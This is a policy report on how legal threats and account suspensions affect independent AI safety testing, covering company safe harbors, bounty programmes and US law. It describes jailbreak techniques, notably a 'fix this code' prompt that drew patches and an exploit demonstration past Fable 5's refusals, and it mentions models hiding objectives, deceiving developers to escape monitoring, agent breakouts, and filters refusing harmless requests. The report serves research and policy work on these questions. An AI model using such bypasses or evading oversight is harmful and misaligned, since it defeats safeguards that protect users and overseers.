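Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, but he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still published images from its generator that nearly copied film scenes. Southen co-wrote the paper that reports the suspensions, so his account is first-hand but not independent.

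Midjourney's terms also warned users that if their knowing infringement of copyright cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause is about infringers, but a researcher who deliberately prompts for a film scene to see whether the model memorised it can't be sure that Midjourney would treat her differently. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues mention a milder term in Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open model, that ends a user's rights if she uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

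*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes a more serious claim, that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers were told to redact findings. The claim is second-hand and includes no names or dates, so it deserves little weight.

Legal uncertainty may affect even evaluators who work by agreement with a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes legal protection for them, partly because perceived legal risk gives them a reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. This is an argument about incentives, not a finding that evaluators have done either.

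### The comparison with social media

Social media companies have taken stronger action against researchers than AI developers have. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on the platform. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on its platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to defend itself for months.

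This history makes a lawsuit by an AI developer easier to imagine, but it could be misleading, because AI developers have less need to sue than social media companies do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out that social media posts are often public, while a model's answers are visible only to the person who prompted it, and the leading models require accounts. An AI developer can therefore cut off much of an unwelcome study by closing an account.

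### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, the US government responded to a reported safeguard bypass by acting against the model rather than the people who had tested it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

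Researchers at Amazon gave Fable 5 code that contained known vulnerabilities. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model refused to review the code for security issues but produced patches when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". To write a patch, the model has to find the flaw, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

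The report reached the White House, and Amazon's chief executive discussed it with officials by phone. The Washington Examiner reported that the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls on 12 June, which barred customers abroad and foreign nationals inside the United States from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter.

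Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the report, said the technique was not a jailbreak. In her view, fixing bugs and testing the fixes is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the technique as a minor bypass. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration.

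The administration took the report much more seriously. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so the controls could end, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

It was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because the researchers got an answer that the safeguards were supposed to block. People disagreed about how much the answer mattered. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to refuse many harmless requests, so a prompt could get past them and still yield nothing dangerous. The comparison with other models strongly suggests that happened here, but Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Moussouris had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass. She was apparently wrong, since Anthropic says its new filter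 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the filter also refuses more ordinary coding requests, as she predicted.

The episode is indirect evidence of deterrence. No legal threat against the Amazon researchers has come to light, and they were hardly independent, since Amazon is Anthropic's partner and a major investor in it. But the controls interrupted other people's tests. The AI security group 0DIN had found 11 working jailbreaks in Fable 5 when the suspension ended its access, compared with 91 in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

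The episode also added a new risk to publishing. Researchers could previously expect that reporting a small flaw would have small consequences. In June, a report about what Anthropic describes as routine defensive work led to all customers losing access to a widely used product for more than two weeks. The reviewer, Moussouris, also attracted hostility. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have made matters worse. This is only one anonymous source, but outside experts may remember it when a company next asks for their opinion.

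### Pliny's decision

Pliny the Liberator is a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker who normally publishes quickly. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. 0DIN blamed that jailbreak for the export controls, but Anthropic, CyberScoop and others point to Amazon's report instead.

In July 2026 Pliny withheld a new technique, citing fear of "more model bans". This is the clearest public case of someone in AI holding back a finding because of what the authorities might do. Researchers in the security surveys feared being sued, but Pliny's stated fear was for the model and its users, so a safe harbor that covered only the researcher would not have removed it.

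It is also a single statement about motive, by someone with a reputation to maintain. Withholding the technique may even have been right if it was dangerous and the developer had no fix ready. Whether withholding it did any harm depends largely on whether the developer learned about it privately.

An October complaint about an account ban is weaker evidence because it gives only one side's version and doesn't establish why the company closed the account or whether the activity was good-faith research.

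### Reasons to doubt a large effect

The strongest evidence against a severe chilling effect is the amount of published research. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues listed about twenty papers on attacks against released models. Researchers had got around safeguards by translating requests into less common languages, using persuasion, and fine-tuning the safeguards away through the developers' own services. Much of this work broke the companies' terms on a literal reading, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax".

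There appears to be no public record of an AI developer suing a good-faith safety researcher. OpenEvidence sued competitors, and OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking its products as part of its defence in a copyright case. Researchers do face legal action in ordinary security research. *Research Threats*, a list that disclose.io maintains, includes a city that sued a researcher after a ransomware attack and a German programmer who was fined €3,000 after reporting a vulnerability.

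How much the lack of lawsuits should reassure researchers depends on how many comparable projects have gone ahead. If 1,000 had done so without a lawsuit, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be about 0.3% per project. That is below the break-even point of 0.67% in the illustrative calculation, so the researcher in that example should go ahead. But 1,000 is also an invented number, and the published projects are the ones that somebody already thought safe enough to attempt. The absence of lawsuits over ordinary jailbreak papers is also weak evidence about the risk of extracting hidden instructions.

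Most of the published work tested Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run without an account, or OpenAI's models. Researchers may have chosen these because they are popular or easy to use. But if legal risk and the risk of losing an account push researchers towards open models, some closed products might get little scrutiny even though the total number of papers barely changes. This would most hinder the discovery of backdoors and other flaws specific to one developer's training.

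The evidence makes it likely that legal risk and the risk of losing account access change what some researchers study and publish. The claim that these risks have stopped AI safety testing in general is hard to reconcile with the literature. How much useful work they have deterred is unknown.

### What would go first

Researchers who weigh legal risk against personal reward would first drop projects with high risk and little reward. Large-scale testing of consumer products is probably one example. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) examines health chatbots, whose browser version may behave differently from the one available to software developers because it remembers earlier chats or has extra safety layers. To test what patients see, researchers have to send many automated queries through the browser, which terms of service restrict and bot detection tries to block. The paper concludes that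 researchers have "no reliable permission pathway".

Searches for deeply embedded flaws need thousands of odd, repetitive prompts, often from one account, which looks like an attempt to copy a model or break its safeguards. A striking jailbreak takes an afternoon and may make its discoverer famous, while a search for a backdoor may take months and find nothing. If the provider closes the account halfway through the search, the statistics may be useless.

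Legal uncertainty can easily deter repeat studies, because journals and employers give little credit for them. Yet someone should check whether a developer's fix worked, or whether last year's flaw is still in this year's model. Researchers are also likely to drop tests involving images or agents early, because a mistake can affect people outside the experiment.

Researchers may also finish a test and not report what they found. One respondent to the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had kept a vulnerability private for a decade. This is worse in one respect than not testing, because someone knows about the flaw and it remains unfixed.

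In the invented case, the researcher would probably drop step 2 first, because extracting the hidden instructions carries the most legal risk and she could still publish a weaker paper without it. If she worked for herself, she might also drop step 1, which is the least likely to be illegal but the most likely to trigger an automated limit and make her lose her account.

### How to measure the effect

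Counts of lawsuits and papers don't measure deterrence because they leave out projects that nobody started. A better study would record researchers' plans before legal risk could change them.

A funder could run an experiment to measure how far legal uncertainty deters testing. It would invite researchers, including people without a university post, to submit detailed plans for testing commercial models. It would then randomly choose half of the accepted applicants to receive a written promise from the developer not to sue, with insurance for legal costs. In a separate random draw, it would choose half of all accepted applicants to receive a promise that the developer would not suspend their accounts. All accepted applicants would receive the same funding. After a year, assessors who did not know who had received which promise would check how much of each plan the researcher had carried out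 and published.

If half of the researchers would finish their original plan without protection, and a promise raised that to 65%, the study would need about 340 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the two promises are assigned separately, the study could test each of them with the same 340 people. Testing whether the promises work better together would take roughly four times as many people, assuming an effect of the same size.

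The experiment would need several developers to cooperate, and those willing might be the ones researchers fear least. It would also miss people who never apply. The funder could partly correct for this by first surveying a random sample of authors and security professionals about projects they had dropped in the past two years, and following up persistently with those who did not answer.

A less expensive study could use policy changes that companies have already made. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. The study could compare the growth in independent tests of OpenAI's models before and after that change with the growth for developers whose policies stayed the same. However, OpenAI's models were also becoming more popular, which would attract researchers anyway. The new policy should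 affect tests that need an account more than research on models people can download, so the study could also compare those two groups.

Someone could also repeat the permission study with AI developers, using perhaps 20 researchers instead of four and sending each company the same plan under different affiliations. This would show who can get permission, though not how many people give up without asking.

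## What do AI companies promise outside researchers?

OpenAI has promised not to sue researchers for studying how its models behave. Anthropic's promise covers only research into conventional security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other people's accounts. Neither company generally promises to keep researchers' accounts open while they test its models, although AI researchers seem to fear losing their accounts at least as much as being sued.

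### What has changed since 2024

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. The safe harbors they found mostly covered traditional security problems, while the companies' usage policies forbade jailbreaks and other tests of a model's behaviour. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

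Stanford HAI concluded in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. It relied on the same survey, so its conclusion is not independent evidence that nothing had improved since then. Stanford's brief adds that many AI companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but kept the pledge unevenly.

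Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, as of August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one, but only for certain kinds of flaw.

OpenAI has also simplified its safe harbor. In 2024 the safe harbor covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". OpenAI's bug bounty policy on the platform Bugcrowd now extends it to "model issues research" and does not require researchers to be academics. Anthropic has changed its policies much less. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of its models. Its bounty policy, posted in May 2026, still puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, although the company welcomes reports about them by email.

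The table's entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' own policies, except for Anthropic's entry on appeals. That entry and the rows for Google and Meta come from the 2024 survey, whose findings may be out of date. The survey did not include Microsoft or xAI.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Safety flaws, or only security? | Protection from suspension | Who decides good faith | Limits on publication | Appeal |
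|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for research that follows its bounty rules | Both, though jailbreaks earn no reward | None for researchers in its access programme | OpenAI's rules define it | Details stay confidential until OpenAI agrees to release them, which it aims to do within 90 days | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, for research that follows its bounty rules | Only security | Only for approved collaborators of its staff | Anthropic, in its "sole determination" | No disclosure before Anthropic confirms in writing, with no deadline | None found in 2024 |
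| Google (2024) | Bug bounty, but unclear whether it had a safe harbor | Only security | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | None found |
| Meta (2024) | Yes | Only security | None reported | Meta, at its "sole discretion" | Not reported | None found |

The wording of these promises can matter as much as their scope. OpenAI's policy states that researchers who comply with it are "authorized to perform testing", while Anthropic promises only that it will not take legal action. OpenAI's wording would therefore help a researcher defend against both a prosecutor's CFAA charge and a claim by OpenAI, but Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic.

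Anthropic also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This is rather circular, because researchers want a safe harbor when they can't tell whether their tests are lawful. A court might read the condition more leniently, since otherwise the promise would protect only people who hardly need it.

OpenAI tells researchers to use the Bugcrowd programme for all communication about vulnerabilities, but forbids them to report jailbreaks and similar issues there and directs them to a feedback form instead. OpenAI's security team authorises publication, and it is unclear whether its 90-day target applies to reports submitted through the form.

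### HackerOne's standard promise

Companies can adopt a standard safe harbor instead of writing their own. HackerOne (2026) announced one for AI research on 20 January 2026, which its customers can use as it stands. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity", which directly addresses the CFAA problem. It covers research on an AI system that the adopting company owns or controls, if the researcher reports it while that company's programme is active.

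The reporting condition creates some doubt about whether research that finds nothing is protected. A researcher who sends 30,000 prompts without finding a flaw has no vulnerability to report, so she would be wise to report the negative result. The condition also leaves her legally exposed if the company closes its programme between her test and her report.

A second clause exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any restriction in the company's terms of service or usage policy that might interfere with it. This removes most of the contract risk. It should also make a suspension harder to justify, because the researcher has broken no applicable rule. The statement doesn't mention accounts, though, so if an automated system closed hers, she would have no stated right to get it back.

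The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypasses technological measures that protect the AI system, which covers a claim under section 1201. The promise not to report her is valuable because a prosecutor may never hear about a test unless the company complains.

If someone else sues a researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that she did her research in good faith, as long as she asks for this and the company has the relevant information. Its support could be useful evidence, but it would not cover her legal fees or end the case.

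HackerOne's definition of good faith covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it includes tests for bias and weak code as well as break-ins. It also omits the Justice Department's strict word "solely", which HackerOne keeps in its safe harbor for security research. The definition may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until the company pays or copying an AI system to create a competing product. Training a small model on an AI system's answers to study subliminal learning would probably be acceptable, as long as the researcher wasn't building a competitor.

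The last limit is the most important for deeply embedded flaws. Suppose a bank adopts the statement for a customer chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank can authorise tests of its chatbot but not research on the developer's model. If the fault is in the model's weights, the researcher needs the developer's permission too, and the developer could still block the bank's account because of the researcher's prompts.

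HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, it recommends that they look to best practices in the field. A researcher might struggle to hold a company to this advice, because it appears in HackerOne's guidance and not in the statement itself. The statement's only instruction for doubtful cases is that researchers ask the company.

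### Has any AI developer adopted it?

No leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor, and the launch statement named no adopters. Customers have to switch on the AI safe harbor themselves, whereas HackerOne enables its security safe harbor by default for new programmes.

Anthropic is the most obvious candidate to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor because it runs its bounties on that platform. The field for the AI safe harbor is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. This suggests that Anthropic has not adopted it, but the field for the security safe harbor is also blank, so the record could be incomplete. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, a rival platform, so it would have to copy HackerOne's wording or write something similar.

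CyberScoop reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their research programmes, and that neither responded to its request for comment. Even if Anthropic adopted HackerOne's safe harbor, its current programme would still exclude jailbreaks, because adoption does not change a programme's scope, according to HackerOne's guidance.

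### Bug bounties

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Bounties for conventional software work fairly well because someone can usually reproduce a bug, fix it and check the fix. Most flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to handle this way. OpenAI says in its security bounty policy that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

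Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must get past the company's filters and draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Researchers apply to join, and those Anthropic accepts get free use of a system that reflects its latest model and filters, for authorised red-teaming only.

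In return, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever they submit. A researcher outside the programme, without this agreement, can publish her jailbreak sooner, but she has no safe harbor.

OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March, mainly for flaws in its agents. One category is indirect prompt injection that makes a user's agent leak private information or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. This threshold filters out flukes but also excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

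The new programme also excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms and invites researchers to apply. SecurityWeek reported that the programme follows the rules of the security bounty, with several additions. The same safe harbor and limits on publication should therefore apply.

If OpenAI were the developer in the invented case, one category of its Safety Bug Bounty could help the researcher. It covers vulnerabilities that expose proprietary information, and hidden instructions may well qualify. OpenAI might therefore pay people to attempt Step 2, the riskiest of her steps under the CFAA and trade secret law. She would have to keep the result confidential until OpenAI released it, so she should ask beforehand whether she could mention it in her paper.

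Her main finding fits much less well. If a model writes weak code somewhat more often for one organisation than for others, there is no single exploit to demonstrate, and the developer might have to retrain the model to fix the problem. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It may also reward researchers who submit academic papers on model safety, but only in "very limited cases". That route seems to suit her better, though she would have to finish the study first with no assurance of payment.

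Outsiders may also find it hard to follow what happens after someone reports a safety flaw. Security researchers identify known software flaws by their CVE numbers in a public catalogue. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks and other model-safety flaws, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether two researchers have found the same flaw or whether OpenAI has fixed it.

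### Researcher access programmes

Access programmes mostly give researchers credits for the ordinary product. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a standard grant of $1,000 in credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority. Staff evaluate applications once a month and sometimes receive thousands of them in a week. They do not reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain rejections.

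A thousand dollars would give the researcher in the invented case about 3.3 cents for each of her 30,000 prompts. If output cost $15 per million tokens, that would buy roughly 2,200 tokens per answer, before the cost of the prompts. That is enough for a short program, so money may not be the main obstacle to step 1. But grant holders get only standard models, without the fine-tuning she needs for step 3.

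They also get no exemption from the usage policy. Anthropic acts when an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations, but it does not publish that rate on the programme's page. It also recommends that a research programme with many members share one account. In a large university group, one member's jailbreaks might therefore get everyone suspended.

Anthropic makes an exception for people who already work closely with one of its employees. The employee can ask for internal approval, and if it is granted, Anthropic labels the account so that its enforcement staff know about the research. This is the nearest thing to a technical safe harbor in either company's programmes, but a connection to an employee is a formal condition. Longpre and colleagues had heard complaints in 2024 that connections also helped people get into OpenAI's programme.

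OpenAI offers researchers credits for its publicly available models and reviews applications four times a year. Recipients must follow its usage policies, and applicants are asked to read its policy on sharing and publication. Bans are evidently common enough that OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* has a standard answer for people who think their research got their account banned, which begins by repeating that researchers must follow the usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* let users appeal enforcement decisions, but OpenAI keeps the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably thinks this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

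OpenAI also selects people for a network of outside red-teamers. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions each piece of work and chooses which members to use, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI's safety fellowship provides a stipend and mentoring. Fellows have more time for research but, like the recipients of credits, get no access to internal systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

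In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. This could give a few outsiders far better access than any programme above. In July, Anthropic listed the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR among the organisations that had tested its models. Anthropic's staff evaluated models on the company's own infrastructure, while outside evaluators used the same kind of programming interface as customers. An embedded evaluator could in principle also look at training records, earlier test results and unreleased models.

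The evaluators' independence would depend on the terms. If the company chooses them and can end the arrangement at will, they have a reason to avoid upsetting the company. If the company reviews their findings before publication, outsiders need to know whether it can change or delay them. An evaluator who sees trade secrets will have to accept some confidentiality, but the agreement could limit it to named kinds of information and leave her free to publish her conclusions.

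Embedding evaluators also doesn't replace uninvited testing. Someone first has to think of trying that organisation's name and notice the pattern of weak code, and a handful of invited experts will not think of everything. An evaluator with access to training data might then find the source quickly. But the pledges don't improve the legal position of the person who noticed the pattern unless she is one of those invited.

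### Why companies keep discretion

The best reason for companies to keep discretion over suspensions is that misuse can look like research. A person who asks a model for help with a pathogen may be testing its safeguards or trying to make the pathogen, and the prompts could be identical. If declaring good faith were enough to avoid suspension, attackers could declare it too.

This argument is much stronger for suspensions than for lawsuits. Closing an account can stop harm while it is happening, whereas a lawsuit comes months later. A company that promised not to sue researchers could also still sue anyone who turned out not to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues similarly argue that a legal safe harbor would not enable more misuse, because researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards. Companies could therefore give up much of their discretion to sue without losing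 their main protection against attackers.

Weak reports are a more ordinary problem, because engineers who read hundreds of them have less time for good ones. Anthropic's bounty policy requires researchers to submit a working demonstration and lets the company close reports generated by automated scanners or written by AI systems if they are false or merely theoretical. But a company can refuse to pay for a report, or even to read it, without keeping the right to sue the researcher who sent it.

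Security justifies some control over publication. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions could be dangerous as soon as it is published, so the developer needs time to respond. Anthropic's need for a veto is less clear after it has fixed the jailbreak. The old technique may still help someone attack another company's model or a future version of the same one. That could justify withholding the exact prompts, but a researcher could usually still publish a general description and the failure rate.

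Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment. None gives this as a reason, and the terms do not show how much it matters. But a sole-discretion clause would make this motive easy to act on, because the company does not have to explain its decision.

### Can a researcher rely on a promise the company can withdraw?

Companies can rewrite their policies at any time. Anthropic reserves the right to do so by publishing a new version, but says that vulnerabilities disclosed before a change "will remain subject to the policy then in effect". This most naturally means that the old policy continues to protect researchers who have already reported a vulnerability. There is no such assurance for a researcher who is halfway through a six-month study and has nothing to report yet.

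US law gives researchers some help. Under a doctrine called *promissory estoppel*, a court can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a full contract. A company would also struggle to persuade a judge that testing was unauthorised if it had publicly authorised that kind of testing at the time. Changing the policy later would affect future tests far more than past ones.

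A sole-discretion clause weakens this protection because the company can say that the researcher never met the conditions. Courts in many states expect a party to use contractual discretion honestly, so Anthropic probably could not declare bad faith merely because it disliked a paper. But proving that motive would be slow and expensive, and the researcher wanted the safe harbor to prevent such a dispute.

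Yet even an imperfect promise may change what researchers do. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a researcher faced an expected legal cost of $4,000 and would gain $3,000 from the test. The test would become worthwhile if she believed a promise would cut the risk of threats and lawsuits by more than a quarter. OpenAI's promise could plausibly do that for research on model behaviour. Anthropic's would do little for such research because it does not cover it.

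That calculation leaves out the risk of suspension, which a promise not to sue does not change. Before starting step 1, the researcher should save dated copies of the policies and ask the developer in writing whether they cover her plan. A clear yes would be much better than a general policy, because it would come from someone who knew exactly what she planned to do. But a refusal would leave her worse off than not asking, because the developer would have told her personally not to run the test.

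## What protection do governments give?

Governments could give researchers firmer protection than companies do, because a developer can quickly rewrite its own policy but not a statute. So far, governments have mostly protected people who look for security holes. Belgium and Portugal have put exemptions for them into law, Britain has announced a reform, and the United States relies on instructions to federal prosecutors. None of these clearly covers a study of bias or of a model's hidden objectives. The European Union's code of practice deals with AI models directly, but its protection goes to evaluators whom the developer has selected.

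### The Justice Department's instructions to prosecutors

On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA (Marañon, 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*). The department defines such research as studying security flaws carefully and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety.

The instruction is in the Justice Manual, the Department's handbook for its lawyers. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), it applies if the available evidence shows that the person was doing such research and intended to do it. A dated research plan and a log of every prompt would be good evidence of both.

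Federal prosecutors can't easily ignore the policy. The Department of Justice requires them to consult its specialist computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section recommends against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General, the Department's second-ranking official, and in some cases needs that official's approval. A local federal prosecutor would therefore find it hard to bring a test case over a jailbreak on their own initiative.

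However, the researcher can't enforce any of this. The Manual states that it creates no legal rights. Legal experts cited in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) warned that a defendant could not use the guidelines as a defence in court. If a prosecutor ignored the policy, the researcher's lawyer could complain to the Department, but the judge would still have to apply the statute.

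The lesser-known part of the policy may help AI researchers more. It limits the charge of exceeding authorized access, whatever the defendant's motives. Prosecutors may bring that charge only if computer code or configuration divides the computer into separate areas and the defendant knowingly entered an area closed to her. The Department's example is a person with one email account who reads other users' emails. A division that exists only in a contract is not enough. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* also notes that the Department's comments emphasized technical barriers.

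A researcher who studies bias can rely on this limit even if her work is not "security research". In the invented case, step 1 is well outside what the Department says it will charge. Step 2, the attempt to extract the hidden instructions, is probably outside it too, unless the researcher has to get past a separate filter, which is the closest thing in the case to a coded barrier.

The Manual allows prosecutors to treat someone as unauthorized once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission, for example in a clear written demand that the person received and understood. A researcher who keeps testing after such a demand would have to rely on the good-faith exemption alone.

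The exemption also does not cover people merely because they call themselves researchers. The Department says that finding flaws in order to extort the owner is not good faith. Asking for a reward under a bounty programme is very different from threatening to publish unless the company pays, but an uninvited researcher who asks for money in her first email could easily seem to be attempting extortion.

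### People whom the federal policy doesn't bind

The policy does not affect companies' civil claims under the CFAA, so Mondaq concludes that it gives researchers no concrete assurance against liability. A company could even cite the policy's narrow definition to argue that a study of offensive answers was not the kind of research the government had in mind, though a judge could disregard that argument.

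The federal policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their states' own computer crime laws. In October 2021 a reporter for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in its source code. He told the state and held his story until it had fixed the problem. Governor Mike Parson called him a hacker and referred the matter to a county prosecutor, who decided about four months later not to bring charges. The federal policy came out a few months after that, but it would not have restrained the governor or the prosecutor even if it had been in force.

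The policy also does not cover other federal offences. If an AI system produced illegal images or restricted weapons data during a test, good faith under the CFAA would not protect the researcher from charges under the laws on that material.

### Why "security" may not include AI safety

Under the Department's definition, a researcher must be testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". The definition also includes the word "safety", but it applies to what she does with her results. Someone who looks for racist answers in order to make a chatbot safer meets the condition about results but may not meet the one about the flaw.

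The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists several kinds of AI testing that existing protections may not cover, including tests for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and synthetic intimate images. For deeply embedded flaws, protection would probably also depend on whether the flaw counts as a security flaw. A backdoor that an attacker planted through poisoned data looks like one, because someone can exploit it. A tendency to write weaker code for one organisation could reasonably count too, since that code puts computers at risk. A hidden objective is harder to classify as a security flaw unless someone can use it to make the model act against its users. A researcher may not know which of these flaws a model has until she finishes the study.

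After the 2024 copyright rulemaking, the Center reported that the Department had announced it was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne asked the Department to explain how the 2022 policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in January 2026 that the policy's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The Department had not issued further guidance by then and does not appear to have issued any since.

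The lack of an answer doesn't mean the Department intends to prosecute. Its officials had supported clearer protection for AI research in their letter to the Copyright Office. But if a researcher's lawyer asks for something definite, the researcher can point only to a policy about security and a letter about a different statute.

### State laws for employees and auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

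None of this protects an uninvited researcher, because she isn't an employee. Even a contracted evaluator would have trouble using the law, because it protects "covered employees" and a contractor normally isn't one.

Independent researchers can report some AI flaws to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, the office has to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means a risk to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

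That last category could include a dangerous hidden objective, but it excludes deception that appears during an evaluation designed to bring it out. A careful test for hidden objectives is such an evaluation, so the same behaviour might be a reportable incident if a researcher came across it in ordinary use but not if she found it by testing for it. She could still tell the Office what her test found, but she would have no immunity for the testing.

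The law may also help outsiders by requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. An independent test could show that such a statement is wrong, and the Attorney General could then investigate. The researcher can't bring the case herself.

Two other California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of people who assess AI systems for clients, and rules for their conduct. Under an early version of SB 813, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend against some injury lawsuits. Illinois's SB 315 covers people who work for a developer or are formally engaged to check its work. A researcher who tests a model on her own initiative has no client or official role, so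 she gains little from such measures.

Washington State's computer crime statute is more useful to an independent researcher than the Justice Department's later policy. The statute excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of acting without authorization, and it defines this research in nearly the same terms as the policy, including the reference to a security flaw. Unlike the policy, the exclusion is part of a statute, so a defendant can rely on it in court. It does not stop another state from applying its own law to a test that crosses state lines, as a test of a hosted model usually does.

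### The White House guidance of November 2026

The federal government has recently been more interested in getting companies to report incidents. President Trump's AI task force, formally the Super Intelligence Force, met on 12 November 2026 and discussed legal relief for organisations that come forward. Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit.

According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says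 companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes advice to regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

These groups overlap, and the task force may have meant all of them. No account mentions independent researchers, which is odd because they had uncovered some of the incidents that prompted the meeting. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

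Adding researchers to the guidance would not help them much. The guidance is a request for agencies to be lenient with regulated companies. A researcher mostly fears that a developer will take legal action against her or close her account, and a regulator can't prevent either by promising leniency.

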